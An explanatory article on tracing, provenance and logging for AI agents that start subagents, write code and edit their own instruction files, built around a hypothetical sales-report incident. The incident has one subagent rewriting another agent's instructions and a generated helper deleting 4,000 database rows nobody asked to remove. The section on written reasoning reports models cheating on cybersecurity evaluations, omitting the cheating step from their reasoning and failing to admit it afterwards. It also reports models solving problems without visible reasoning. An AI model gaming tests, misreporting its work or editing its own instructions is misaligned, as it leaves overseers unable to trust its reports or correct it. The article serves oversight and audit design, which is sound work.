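# Tracing the behaviour of AI agents that start other agents, write software and modify themselves

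## What a trace is and how spawned agents, written code and self-modification break it

Tracing means recording a computer system's operations so that someone can later follow an effect back to the request that caused it. Engineers have traced ordinary software this way since the 2000s. AI agents are harder to trace because they can start other agents, write and run their own programs, and change the instructions they work from. Each of these can break the link between an effect and the request, agent and decision behind it.

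An agent here is a language model run in a loop. On each pass, the model reads what has happened so far and chooses an action. The harness, an ordinary program around the model, carries out the action and returns the result to the model. It also builds the model's prompts and keeps its memory. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, from Claude developer Anthropic, uses "agent" for the harness and the model together, so a change to either one changes the agent.

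A tool call is a model's request for the harness to do something. Without tool calls, a model only produces text. AAIF's *agent observability what to track first*, a guide to monitoring agents, describes a tool call as the point where model output becomes action, such as a search, a file edit, a shell command, a database write or a payment.

As the loop runs, the harness keeps a transcript of the prompts, the model's output, the tool calls and their results. Each transcript belongs to one agent instance, which is a single running copy of an agent with its own context, start and end. Thousands of instances can share one model, so knowing that Claude took an action does little to identify which instance took it.

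### How tracing works in ordinary software

By 2010, a single Google web search could involve thousands of machines and many separate services. If it was slow, an engineer looking at the total time could not tell which service was at fault. *Dapper, a Large-Scale Distributed Systems Tracing Infrastructure* (Sigelman, Barroso and colleagues, 2010) describes the system Google built for this problem. In its small example, a user's request reaches a front-end server, which calls two other servers. One replies at once, and the other must first call two more. Each of these five servers logs its messages while handling many requests at the same time, so an engineer needs a way to tell which log lines belong to the same request. One could guess from timing statistics, but Dapper tags every line with an identifier for the original request.

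A trace is the set of spans from one request, and a span is a record of one timed operation. Each span has a name, a start, an end, its own identifier and usually the identifier of its parent, the operation that called for it. All the spans in a trace share a trace identifier, and the span with no parent is the root. OpenTelemetry's *Traces*, part of the documentation of a widely used open tracing standard, gives a small example with a root span named "hello" and two other spans that list its identifier as their parent. Anyone with the three records can rebuild the tree by matching identifiers, even if the records came from different machines.

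Tracing depends on the identifiers reaching each new operation. The information passed along is called the trace context, and web services usually send it in the request's `traceparent` header. In an example from OpenTelemetry's *Context propagation*, a shop's front end calls a product catalogue, which copies the trace and parent identifiers from that header into its own spans. Nobody can predict when queued work will start, so it may get its own trace, with a recorded link back to the earlier one.

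Nearly all of Google's programs used the same libraries for running tasks and calling each other, so Sigelman and colleagues could put Dapper's tracing code in those libraries (under 1,000 lines in C++ and under 800 in Java) and reach almost every program in production. This worked even though engineers did not know in advance which services a search would touch, and teams added new ones from week to week. Of several thousand applications, 73 needed some manual help to pass the trace context along. A very small number did not support tracing at all because they used communication code that Dapper did not cover.

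*Towards an Agent Operating System* (Steinder and Franke, 2026) contrasts services, which interact along paths that engineers have designed and checked, with agents, which decide how to interact as they run. Nobody can validate the agents' interaction patterns beforehand. An investigator also can't count on rerunning an agent to recover what the record left out, because the same input can produce different behaviour each time.

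### A running example: the nightly sales report

Suppose a user asks agent A to speed up a nightly sales report. A starts two subagents, B and C, each a separate agent instance with part of the task. B writes a Python script, which generates the source code of a small helper program in Rust and compiles it. C schedules the helper to run every night at 02:00. C also adds a line to the instruction file that A reads whenever it starts, telling A to use the helper for sales reports. All three agents then terminate.

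At 02:00 the job deletes 4,000 rows from the sales database. The next day someone opens a new session of A, which reads the edited file and follows it.

The first place to look is A's transcript, but how much it records depends on the harness. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, is a reasonable example of current practice. According to Anthropic's *Subagents in the SDK*, a subagent's intermediate tool calls and results stay inside the subagent, and only its final message returns to the parent. The harness stores each subagent's transcript in a separate file. For the sales report, this produces roughly the following:

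| Event | In A's transcript | In other transcripts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The user asks for a faster report | The full request | Only what A passes on to B and C |
| A starts B and C | Both tool calls, with the instructions A wrote | The same instructions, at the top of B's and C's transcripts |
| B writes the Python script | Whatever B's final message mentions | The script, in B's transcript |
| The script generates and compiles the Rust helper | Whatever B's final message mentions | The command and anything it printed; probably not the Rust code |
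| C schedules the helper and edits the instruction file | Whatever C's final message mentions | Both actions, in C's transcript |
| The helper deletes 4,000 rows | Nothing | Nothing |
| A new session follows the edited file | Nothing | The new line, in the new session's transcript, without its author |

Someone reading only A's transcript would find a request, two delegations and two reports of success, all of which could be accurate. When a subagent finishes, Claude Code usually includes the subagent's identifier in the result it returns to the parent. An investigator can therefore use the identifiers in A's transcript to find B's and C's transcripts, unless the harness has already deleted them in its periodic clean-up.

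### A new agent can start without its parent's identifiers

B and C are the easy case because A started them through the harness's own tool. Anthropic's *Monitoring*, the guide to what Claude Code can export, describes how the harness places a subagent's spans under the span of the tool call that started it and labels them with the subagent's identifier. This works only if someone has turned on tracing, a beta feature that is off by default.

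An agent that can run shell commands can start another agent by running the command that launches it. The identifiers then have to reach the new agent by a different route. With tracing on, Claude Code puts them in an environment variable, a named value that a program passes to the programs it starts. A new Claude Code session running without a human at the keyboard reads the variable and joins the existing trace. An interactive session ignores the variable, to avoid picking up a stray value from its surroundings, and starts its own trace, which leaves two traces with no recorded connection. An agent from another company may not look for the variable, and one on another machine will not receive it unless something passes it across.

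This is more than an occasional problem because one agent can start many others. In Claude Code, the model chooses when to start subagents and how many, and subagents can start their own. The default limits are three layers below the main agent and 20 subagents at once, and Anthropic offers a separate tool for runs with dozens to hundreds of agents. When Dapper lost track of a program, an engineer could find the program and add the missing code. That fix is harder to apply to a subagent that nobody planned for and that may exist for only two minutes.

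Losing the identifier also does more harm between agents than between two web services. A subagent normally starts without its parent's conversation and receives only a written instruction from the parent. B's transcript therefore opens with A's paraphrase of the job. If A turned "speed up the report" into "clear out whatever slows the report down", an investigator needs the link to A's transcript to notice the change.

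### A program acts where the harness recorded only a command

B ran its script with one tool call. B's transcript includes the text of that command, but the trace that Claude Code exports to a company's monitoring system omits it by default. The trace includes only the tool's name, how long the call took and the name of the command's first program, which is replaced with "other" if it isn't on a fixed list of common programs.

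With the full text turned on, the command would read something like "run build_helper.py", but everything of interest happened inside the script. *ExecWeave* (Wong and Chen, 2026) describes this as a gap between what an agent's software reports and what a machine does. A recorded command does not prove that the program ran. If the program starts another program, accesses a file nobody mentioned or opens a network connection, those effects may not appear in the agent's record. In the example, the chain runs from a shell to Python, the Rust compiler, the helper and then the database, but the harness recorded only the first step.

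The script could have joined the trace. Claude Code passes the trace context to every shell command it runs while tracing is on, and a program that reads it can record its own spans under the same trace. But B would have had to write that tracing code into both the script and the Rust program the script generated. It would also have had to configure where both programs send their records, because Claude Code does not pass its own export settings to the programs it starts. Programs outside the tracing system were rare at Google, but code that an agent writes in the middle of a task is likely to be outside it.

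### The agent that changed is not the agent on record

C's third action wrote one line in a text file of a kind that helps determine how the agent behaves in Claude Code. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* describes two kinds of these files. People write instruction files, which the harness loads at the start of every session. The agent writes memory notes, and every later session for the same code repository loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of them, whichever limit comes first. An agent with permission to edit files can also change the instruction files, as C did.

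So the A that starts on the second day has the same name, model and harness software as the A of the day before, but behaves differently. A record that identifies the agent as "A, running such-and-such a model" cannot distinguish the two. An investigator who tests today's A to learn why it delegated the work as it did yesterday is testing a different agent. An investigator trying to explain today's behaviour will not find the cause in today's request, because the cause is a line that C wrote in a session that has ended.

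Anthropic notes that the model treats these files as context and isn't forced to follow them, so editing a line makes some behaviour more likely but doesn't guarantee it. An agent that rewrites the harness's own code could change itself much more thoroughly, and the versions before and after the change might have little in common except the name.

### Four questions inside "who did this?"

The company will probably first ask "who did this?" about the missing rows. That is at least four questions in one, and answering each takes different evidence.

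Knowing what happened here means knowing which rows disappeared, when, and through which program. Transcripts are weak evidence of this. In an example from Anthropic, an agent ends by saying it has booked a flight, but someone has to check the airline's database to know whether the booking exists.

The deletion has no single obvious cause. The helper sent the command, but without the script there would have been no helper, and without the schedule it would not have run at 02:00. A's wording may have mattered as well. In *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey of this field, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguish what happened from what influenced an outcome, and both from the evidence that would justify it. For example, a false note in an agent's memory can cause an action without justifying it. Wong and Chen point out that a shared identifier can show that two records concern the same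 request without showing that one event caused the other.

Attribution means finding the request, agent instance, agent version and step that an effect came from. It can fail even when the cause is clear. B wrote the code and C scheduled it, but neither was running when the rows disappeared. Knowing which program acted may not identify the agent, since a subagent can share a running program with its parent, and two agents can issue commands through the same program. Wong and Chen argue that a false attribution can do more damage than an explicit "unknown", because it blames one agent for what another did. That seems right, at least when someone will act on the answer.

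Responsibility for the deletion may lie with the user, the company that gave an agent write access to its sales data, or the developer of the harness. People can't determine this from a log alone, though they will read a diagram with an arrow from B to the deletion as if it showed who was responsible. The log can provide facts for that decision, and Steinder and Franke list auditable, attributable actions among the things companies need from agents to comply with regulation.

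### Three places to take evidence

The first place is the harness and the messages it exchanges with the model. These contain the user's request, the model's stated reasons, the delegations and the tool calls. Of the three places, only this one has much evidence about why an agent acted, but its coverage ends where a tool call hands over to another program.

The second place to observe an agent is the operating system. Every program on a machine has to go through it to open a file, start another program or use the network, whatever language the program is written in and whether or not its author thought about tracing. An observer there could have recorded the scheduler starting the helper at 02:00 and the helper connecting to the database, but not that the helper had anything to do with a request about a sales report. *AgentSight* (2025) presents a tool that monitors both places from outside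 the agent. It reads the encrypted model traffic to find what the agent intends, and the requests to the operating system to find what it does.

The third is outside services, which include the database, the model provider and any remote tool the agent calls. Observation on the user's own machine stops at the network connection, and what happens beyond it is visible only if the service keeps records and shares them. Some services can join the trace directly. For instance, when Claude Code connects directly to Anthropic's service with tracing on, each model request carries the trace context, and the reply includes an identifier for the provider's side. The sales database in the example does not do this. If someone had switched on its log, it would contain the deletion command, the time and the name of the account that sent it, which may well be the account the reporting system has always used.

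An investigator would then have three partial records. Matching them by timestamp, though tempting, would not distinguish between two scheduled jobs that connected to the database at 02:00 under that account.

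## Deciding what to record

An investigator can tell the two 02:00 jobs apart only if an engineer chose, before anything went wrong, to save a field other than the time. The obvious way to choose what to save is to list the questions an investigator is likely to ask and identify the data that would answer them.

Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues (2025), in *PROV-AGENT*, give five such questions for a metal 3D printing process under development at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States. For each layer of metal, a physics model produces several possible control settings, each with a score, and an agent picks one with the help of a language model. Each choice feeds into the choice for the next layer, so one bad answer can spread through the part. An engineer might want to know:

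- which inputs led to a decision, all the way back to the first sensor data
- what options the agent had for layer 2, what it chose and what reasons it gave
- which prompt and response lay behind a surprising decision
- how one decision affected later ones
- where a piece of bad data came from and what else it reached

Backward tracing requires every step to save the identifiers of what it read. For forward tracing, each step must also give an identifier to everything it produces, so that later steps can refer to it. The harness also has to save the alternatives the model had available, which are easy to overlook because a list of actions contains only what the agent chose.

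Tracing the sales report requires the same links, backward from the deleted rows to the user's request and forward from C's edit to every session that has since loaded the new line. Because C had changed A's instructions, the company also needs a copy of the instruction files as each session loaded them, to tell which version of A was running. It needs the database's own log to check whether the deletion happened as described.

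### How much one record should cover

An engineer also has to decide how much of a run each record should cover. For agent C, a single record of the whole run might hold the start and end times, the cost and the final message. A record per model call would add C's input before each choice, and a record per tool call would add the scheduling command and the edit to the instruction file. A record per argument would add the source of each value in those tool calls, such as whether the user specified 02:00 or C generated it.

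*Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira, Damianakis et al., 2026) records agents at this finest level. For each tool call, it saves the tool's name, arguments and result. Each argument has a name, a value, its sources (the user's prompt or particular earlier tool calls) and a label for how the agent got the value (verbatim, derived or generated). C's scheduling call might list the time as generated and the helper's file path as verbatim from an earlier directory listing.

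Sequeira and colleagues have the agent itself report these sources. They add instructions for this to its system prompt, add fields to each tool's input form for the answers, and remove those fields before the tool runs. The agent may answer wrongly, so they don't fully trust its reports. One of their checks searches the untrusted text the agent read earlier for the argument's value. This can reveal that the agent named the user as the source of an account number that came from an email.

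Other designers have chosen different units. *AgentTrace* (AlSayyad, Huang and Pal, 2026) describes an earlier scheme, AgentOps, which has separate spans for reasoning, planning, workflows, tasks, tools and model calls. The AgentTrace software writes a record whenever one of the agent's Python methods (a named block of its code) starts or finishes. It also makes "cognitive" records of prompts, responses and written reasoning, and "contextual" records of traffic with databases, web services and files. Every record includes its own identifier, its type, the time, and the trace and span identifiers. However, AgentTrace keeps only summaries of a method's arguments and results, which could be a problem when an investigation depends on the exact text of a command.

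In *Tracing the Messy Middle*, Hou, Li and colleagues (2026) prefer the task as the unit of recording. A task is what a developer wanted done, and it may take several sessions. The task suits the sales report better than any single run, because the deletion happened after all three agents had terminated. But none of the monitoring systems examined in the paper records a task identifier by default, so somebody has to assign one.

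Steinder and Franke attribute the disagreement to the field being young. Designers of operating systems settled on the process as a basic unit, and designers of cloud platforms on the pod (a group of programs that run together), only after years of competing designs. Dozens of agent frameworks still use their own building blocks. Agent loops also nest, since one agent's action can be another agent's input, as when A's single tool call was the input to B.

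Until a standard exists, making one record per tool call seems the best default, as long as each record identifies the run and the task. An investigator can summarise a run from its tool calls but can't recover the individual calls from a summary. Recording where each argument came from is probably worth the extra work only for calls that delete data, spend money or change an agent's instructions.

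### Entities, activities and agents

An engineer needs a vocabulary for the links between records. *PROV-DM* (2013), a widely adopted one from the World Wide Web Consortium, has three kinds of node. An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file, a car or an idea. An activity happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities. An agent bears some form of responsibility for an activity, an entity or another agent's activity. It can be a person, a company or any running program, so the term covers much more than language models in a loop.

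In the sales report, the main relations would look like this:

- **Used:** the compilation used the Rust source code.
- **Was generated by:** the helper was generated by the compilation.
- **Was derived from:** the helper was derived from the source code.
- **Was associated with:** the compilation was associated with B.
- **Acted on behalf of:** B acted on behalf of A, and A on behalf of the user.

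An activity can use one thing and generate another without the second deriving from the first. W3C gives the example of an artist who mixes some paint but never applies it. The artist used the paint while producing the picture, but the picture doesn't derive from it. Likewise, if B read forty files and then wrote one script, the record of those reads doesn't show which files shaped the script.

Because an entity has "fixed aspects", something that changes can count as more than one entity. A car in Boston and the same car in Cambridge can be two entities. So can the instruction file before and after C's edit, with the later version recorded as a revision of the earlier one. A record that identifies the file only by its path would merge the two versions. An agent can also be an entity, so the same method can describe A on the first day and A on the second.

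These definitions also involve responsibility, which is harder to record automatically. Under W3C's definition of delegation, whoever delegates keeps some responsibility for the outcome. Readers can't determine how much from a log, so they should treat a machine-written "acted on behalf of" only as a record of who started whom.

PROV dates from 2013 and doesn't specifically cover prompts or model calls, so Souza and colleagues extend it to include them. They define an AI agent as a type of PROV agent, tool executions and model calls as activities, and prompts and responses as entities. Each model call is linked to a description of the model, including its provider and settings. Each tool execution is linked to the model calls that informed it. An engineer who notices an odd printing decision can trace it back to the tool execution that produced it, then to the model call, then to the prompt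 and response.

To collect this data, a developer adds a line of code above each tool and puts a wrapper around the model. This takes little work for tools the developer wrote, but nobody would do it for the script B wrote halfway through its task. Souza and colleagues demonstrated their queries on a workflow that imitates the printing process, because the live connection between sensors and simulation was unfinished. They show that the links are enough to follow a process whose steps the designers already knew, but they don't report how often links go missing. Their software also saves only an agent's identifier and name, although their data model has room for version details, so an investigator would have to compare prompts to find the change in A's instructions.

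### What influenced an action and what supports it

Wang and colleagues extend PROV into a graph designed for language-model agents. Each node is either an artifact, which has content that a reader can compare with other content, or an occurrence, which has an actor, a start and an end. For example, a tool call is an occurrence and its output is an artifact. Nine kinds of relation connect the nodes. The examples below add a few invented details to the sales report.

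| Relation | Example | How to establish it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Use | The compiler reads the Rust source | From the log |
| Generate | The compiler produces the helper | From the log |
| Update | C's edit creates a new version of the instruction file | From the log if the system keeps versions, otherwise by inference |
| Derive | B's script turns a template into the Rust source | By checking that one content is a transformation of the other |
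| Trigger | The 02:00 timer starts the helper | From the log if the system starts the step on an event, otherwise by a test such as replay |
| Depend-on | A's wording shapes the code B writes | By replay with different wording, or a similar test |
| Support | Timing measurements back up B's claim that the report is faster | By reading both |
| Contradict | B calls the helper read-only, but its code deletes rows | By reading both |
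| Invalidate | A later warning makes C's new instruction unusable | By reading both and checking dates and authority |

Time order is deliberately left off the list. If C edited the instruction file just after B finished, the timing alone doesn't make the edit depend on B's work.

More detailed logging does not help with most of the lower half of the table. A log of every token (a short piece of text, often a word or part of one) still wouldn't show what B would have written if A had phrased the job differently, or whether a measurement justifies a claim. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend logging each step and spending the rest of the budget on replay and on a procedure to help people judge evidence consistently. An agent can behave differently on the same input, so an investigator would have to run B many times with each wording and compare how often it wrote code that deletes rows.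 That requires the exact prompts, file versions, tool results and model settings from the original run, and a provider that still offers the same model.

Wang and colleagues also label each link by whether software emitted it during the run, a person or model inferred it later, or the agent declared it. Without these labels, a reader of the graph can't tell a recorded file access from an agent's account of its own motives. Declared links are the weakest evidence. The argument sources in Agent-Sentry are declared, which is why the text search matters.

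The survey does not directly show how well a full graph of this kind would work in an investigation. It covers 71 works (51 peer-reviewed papers, 17 preprints and 3 standards), which Wang and colleagues found by following citations from 15 starting works. None of the benchmarks it catalogues tests the complete chain. Benchmarks for retrieving documents have good labels for evidence but little on tool calls, while those for tool use have the opposite strengths. No group of benchmarks earned the top rating for provenance relations or for recovery from errors, even though each group received the rating of its best member. The survey may have missed a suitable test, because its selection depended on the starting works and it had no independent second coder. For now, the case for recording all nine relations rests on argument and on tests of separate parts.

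### The model's written reasoning

Many models write out reasoning before they act. If B decided that old rows were slowing the report down, its written reasoning may be the only record of this. The harness should save this text and label it as a declared reason. Wang and colleagues point out that the text is model output, not an observation of the computation behind the model's choice. For example, a model can act on a memory note that its reasoning never mentions.

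The harness may not receive the text of the model's reasoning. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that in May 2026 OpenAI returned summaries of the reasoning and a count of the hidden tokens, while several of Anthropic's models left the reasoning out by default.

Models are also writing down less of their reasoning. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report on tests that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran on models before their release. They found that many of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than they had expected. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, GPT-6 Astra did not need written working to solve mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes.

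The Russian business outlet Инк reported that OpenAI researchers found a similar change between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra. The researchers linked it to design choices, training methods and efforts to save computing power, as well as to greater ability. They cautioned that a model's ability to alter its written reasoning does not prove it intends to deceive.

Written reasoning may be missing where an investigator most needs it. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* describes OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra, in which some successful simulated attacks contained only tool calls and no written reasoning. In earlier AISI tests, all five models sometimes cheated over 475 runs each. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) reports that some models wrote almost nothing about the step where they cheated. Asking them afterwards didn't reliably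 fill the gap, since they named what they had done and called it wrong less than half the time.

A record should make sense without the model's reasoning. It should also note whether the provider returned the full reasoning, a summary or nothing, along with the token count if there is one. Otherwise, a later reader can't tell whether the model produced no reasoning or the provider withheld it.

### Storage and sampling

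Suppose 1,000 agents make 200 model calls each, and every call adds 500 tokens to the agent's context. If the harness saves the full context each time, it stores 500 tokens for an agent's first call, 1,000 for the second and 100,000 for the last. The total for one agent is

500 × (1 + 2 + … + 200) = 500 × 20,100 = 10.05 million tokens.

For all 1,000 agents, that is about 10 billion tokens, or 40 GB at 4 bytes per token. If the harness saves only what each call adds, it stores 100,000 tokens per agent and 100 million in total, or 0.4 GB. The ratio between the two sizes is roughly half the number of calls, so it grows with the length of the run.

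Saving only the additions to each context loses nothing if the harness can rebuild the context exactly. But when a context gets too long, some harnesses replace the older part with a summary. The harness then has to record the summary and which text it replaced, or the rebuilt prompt will include text that was no longer in the model's context.

Another way to save space is to keep only a sample of runs. This works well for common events, such as the usual delay of a tool, but badly for rare ones. If a company keeps 1% of runs at random, a single harmful run has a 99% chance of leaving no record, and the same harm would have to happen about 300 times for a 95% chance of catching it at least once. Sampling works even worse for chains of agents. If the company kept 10% of A's sessions, B's sessions, C's sessions and the helper's nightly runs, choosing each independently, it would have all four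 records only once in 10,000 times. Making one choice for A, B and C together would help, but it would not cover the helper, which runs later and outside their sessions.

Keeping every run that ends in an error would also have missed the sales report, because all three agents reported success before the harm occurred. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on AgentOps*, note that a run can complete successfully and still give an incorrect answer because of hallucinated reasoning. A company could instead keep a short record of every action that changes something and sample only the bulky material, such as long outputs from read-only searches.

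### Keeping secrets out of the record

A coding agent's prompts and transcripts can contain private source code, passwords and unreleased features. A company that copies all of this to a central monitoring service gives thieves a second place to look. Hou and colleagues propose combining the records on the developer's own machine and sending no prompt content to outside collectors. Their prototype reads the agents' transcripts and the log of a gateway, a program through which model requests pass. Its records have five groups of fields:

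- **Identity and session:** the session, the coding agent and a pseudonym for the developer
- **Task:** an identifier, the type of work and the project
- **Routing:** the model requested and the model that answered
- **Execution:** the time, token counts, status and retries
- **Outcome:** what came of the work, such as an accepted code change

In a 93-day trial with four coding agents, the transcripts contained 6,775 requests but the gateway log contained only 91, because the other requests used subscription logins that leave no gateway record. In a separate trace of 60 requests, the transcript named a Claude model, but the gateway had sent the requests to MiniMax-M2.7, a different company's model. An investigator with only the transcript would have tested the wrong model. The trial was small, and Hou and colleagues have not measured how often their software matches a transcript entry to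 the wrong gateway record.

They also worry that employers might use such data to watch their staff. The defaults they suggest include opt-in collection, time limits on keeping raw transcripts, and a ban on using the figures to rank individuals.

Hou and colleagues designed these fields for studying cost and productivity, and they don't contain enough detail on their own to investigate an incident. An investigator could use them to find out when B made a request and how many tokens it used, but not which command it ran. The full transcript stays on the developer's machine, where an agent with permission to edit files might alter it, so it needs protection against tampering. A workable compromise is to send identifiers, times, tool names and hashes (short fingerprints of a file's content) to a central store, and keep the contents locally under restricted access. The harness should replace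 each password with a label before it writes anything, so that an investigator could learn which password B used without seeing it.

The law sets a minimum for some systems. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, such as those used for hiring or credit scoring, to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Providers and the organisations using the systems must generally keep the logs they control for at least six months. Under a 2026 amendment, these duties apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses that the Act lists and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain regulated products. They would probably not apply to an agent that speeds up a sales report.

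### A minimum record for the sales report

The following would be enough to connect the deleted rows to the user's request without logging every token or every file read.

| When | What to save |
| --- | --- |
| The user makes the request | The user's account, the exact text, the time and a task identifier |
| Any agent instance starts | Its identifier, its parent's identifier, the tool call that started it, the harness version, and a hash and saved copy of each instruction file and memory note it loads |
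| An agent calls the model | What the call adds to or removes from the context, the response, the model requested, the model that answered, its settings, and any reasoning with its status |
| An agent calls a tool | The agent instance, the full command with secrets replaced by labels, the result, and the start and end times |
| An agent or its program creates or changes a lasting file | The path, hashes and copies of the old and new versions, and the program and tool call responsible; this covers the script, the Rust source, the helper, the schedule and the instruction file |
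| The helper starts at 02:00 | The schedule entry, the hash of the helper, and the address and port of its database connection |
| The database deletes the rows | The statement, the time, the account, the number of rows, and the address and port it came from |

An investigator would start with the deletion in the database log and use the address, port and time to find the helper's run. The hash leads from there to the file that B's script compiled, and the saved tool call leads to B. B's parent identifier leads to A, whose record contains the user's request. The schedule entry leads separately to C. The harness can save the first four rows of the table, but recording the file changes made inside B's script and the helper's run at 02:00 requires an observer in the operating system. The last row exists only if someone switched on the database's log.

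## Linking an agent to the agents it starts and talks to

An investigator can trace agent B back to agent A only if B's harness received A's identifiers at the start and saved them. The handover works the same way whether the identifiers travel in a web request, an environment variable or a message.

When A's harness begins work on the user's request, it generates a trace identifier, a random number usually written as 32 hexadecimal digits. To start B, the harness opens a span for the tool call, which has its own 16-digit identifier, and passes both identifiers to B's harness. B's harness keeps the trace identifier, generates a new span identifier for B's run, and records the received span identifier as the parent. If B starts another agent, it passes on the same trace identifier with one of its own span identifiers.

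Web services pass both numbers in the `traceparent` header, and a browser can do the same. In an example from Sentry's *You don’t need to pick one*, a user's click on a web page starts the trace, and the server's spans join it.

A program that starts another on the same machine can pass the trace context in an environment variable instead, as Claude Code does. OpenTelemetry's *Help us stabilize environment variable context propagation* (2026) gives the example of a workflow runner that starts a shell, which starts a build tool, which starts some tests. OpenTelemetry's *Environment Variables as Context Propagation Carriers* sets out the rules: the parent program copies its environment variables, writes the trace context into the copy and starts the child with it. The child reads the context once, as it starts. Each child needs a separate copy, because if A's harness reused one for B and C,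 both would record the same tool call as their parent. Other programs on the machine can often read these variables, so they are a poor place for secrets. The trace identifiers are also weak proof of identity, since any program that has read them can attach them to its own spans.

Messages between an agent and its tools can carry the context too. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). According to AAIF, the version of 28 July 2026 sets standard names for the trace fields that some developers had already been adding informally to each request's metadata. A trace can now follow a tool call from A's harness to the tool's server and on to whatever that server calls. One field, `baggage`, holds labels the developer chooses, such as a task identifier. These labels tend to spread further than people expect, so AAIF advises keeping prompts and secrets out of them.

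### The spans of the sales report

If every handover worked, the first day of the sales report would produce roughly the spans below, all with the same trace identifier. The span identifiers are shortened, and a real run would have many more model calls. In OpenTelemetry's naming, `invoke_agent` is an agent's run, `chat` is a model call and `execute_tool` is a tool call.

| Span | Parent | Agent | Operation |
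| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 01 | none | A | `invoke_agent`: speed up the sales report |
| 02 | 01 | A | `chat`: the model decides to delegate |
| 03 | 01 | A | `execute_tool`: start B |
| 04 | 03 | B | `invoke_agent`: B's run |
| 05 | 04 | B | `chat`: the model writes the script |
| 06 | 04 | B | `execute_tool`: run the script |
| 07 | 01 | A | `execute_tool`: start C |
| 08 | 07 | C | `invoke_agent`: C's run |
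| 09 | 08 | C | `chat`: the model chooses a time |
| 10 | 08 | C | `execute_tool`: schedule the helper for 02:00 |
| 11 | 08 | C | `execute_tool`: edit A's instruction file |

To find out where the schedule came from, a reader starts at span 10 and follows the parents to 08 (C's run), 07 (A's call that started C) and 01 (the user's request). But nothing in the table connects B to C, although C scheduled a program that B had built. The helper's run at 02:00 is also missing, because the machine's scheduler starts it hours after the trace ends and doesn't pass on C's environment variables.

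### How settled OpenTelemetry's agent conventions are

A shared vocabulary matters most when A, B and C run on different companies' software. OpenTelemetry as a whole is mature, and its host, CNCF, declared it ready for widespread production use in *Cloud Native Computing Foundation Announces OpenTelemetry's Graduation* (2026). Its conventions for generative AI, which define the names of spans and fields for models and agents, are much less settled.

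*Beyond Black-Box Benchmarking* (Moshkovich, Mulian and colleagues, 2025) found that these conventions still dealt mostly with model calls and lacked comprehensive support for agents. They have since gained more agent operations. Greptime (2026), a database company, reports that version 1.41 added a span for workflows and split `invoke_agent` into two kinds, one for a call to an agent that runs elsewhere and one for an agent that runs inside the calling program. A remote agent could therefore produce one span on each side of the connection, so a count of agents based on `invoke_agent` spans may include it twice.

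OpenTelemetry moved the conventions to a separate repository in June 2026. As of 21 August, they were still in "Development" status and had no official release there, according to *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026). The rules for environment variables are a release candidate, normally the last stage before a stable version. So the methods for passing identifiers are close to settled, but the names of the operations they connect can still change.

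Products may follow different versions in the meantime. According to IDM's *AI Workflows Get New Visibility from Honeycomb*, Honeycomb's view of agent activity uses version 1.40.0, the version before the split. Honeycomb also explains how customers can rename fields that don't fit the conventions, with Claude Code as its example. Saving the version number with each span is a simple precaution against searching newer records for an old field name and finding nothing.

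### What one product records about subagents

Developers can increasingly get such traces without building the tracing themselves. Smith (2026) reports in *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack* that Anthropic began offering trace export for its API, managed agents and developer kits as a public beta in October 2026. OpenAI's *Tracing*, part of the documentation for its agent platform, includes a worked example based on a recorded session in which a root agent used two subagents in a single 97-second turn. The trace has 24 spans: 3 for agents, 11 for model responses and 10 for tool calls.

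| Agent | Model responses | Tool calls | Duration | Tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Root agent | 6 | 2 to start subagents, 3 to wait for them, 1 to an MCP tool | 97 s | 127,957 |
| First subagent | 2 | 1 command | 24 s | 34,540 |
| Second subagent | 3 | 2 document fetches, 1 `send_input_call` | 21 s | 89,971 |

This is enough to tell which agent ran the command and which fetched the documents. The two subagents' runs partly overlap on the timeline. An agent's duration includes its subagents' work, but its token count does not, so the three token counts add up to the session's total of 252,468.

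The links are less precise than those in the sales report table. Each subagent's parent is the root agent, whereas Claude Code places a subagent under the tool call that started it. An investigator has to compare the contents of the two starting calls to find out which instructions produced which subagent. This is easy with two subagents but tedious with fifty. The second subagent's `send_input_call` presumably sent a message to another agent, but the tree doesn't link it to a recipient.

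OpenAI builds each trace after the turn ends, so watching an agent while it works requires the separate stream of live events. If the user sends a follow-up message after the turn ends, that starts a new turn with its own trace, and the session identifier links the two traces. Searching for sessions by agent identifier finds only those in which that agent was the root, so this search can't find everything a subagent did. A blank token count means the number is unknown, not zero.

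### Why a tree is not enough

A span can have only one parent, so the spans in a trace form a tree. That suits a web search, where each service works for a single caller, but agents can affect each other in at least three ways that a tree cannot represent.

Two agents can share a subagent. Suppose agents A and D both want to know how fast the sales database is, and a single subagent runs one test for both of them. The test's span can list only one of their requests as its parent. If it lists A's, the trace doesn't link D's conclusions to the test.

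Agents working side by side can also exchange messages. If B tells C where to find the helper, that message partly explains what C did next. But C was already running when the message arrived, so the message can't be the parent of C's run.

Links through shared files and memory are the hardest to trace. C's edit to the instruction file changed A's session the next day, but C sent no message and could not have passed identifiers to a session that did not exist yet. Any file that several agents can edit may become a channel between them, even if nobody planned it.

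OpenTelemetry's span links deal with the first two cases. A link is a reference from one span to another, possibly in a different trace, and a span can have any number of them. The speed test could have A's request as its parent and a link to D's request. B's message could have one span for sending and another for receiving, joined by a link.

Representing the shared file requires a more general graph, with nodes for things as well as operations. In the PROV vocabulary, C's edit "generated" a version of the file, and A's new session "used" that version.

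| | Parent edge | Span link | General graph |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Number allowed | One per span | Any number per span | Any number, between operations, files, messages and agents |
| What it requires | The parent's identifiers when the span starts | The other span's identifiers | A way to match records, such as a file's hash |
| Example | A started C | C received B's message | A loaded the file version that C wrote |
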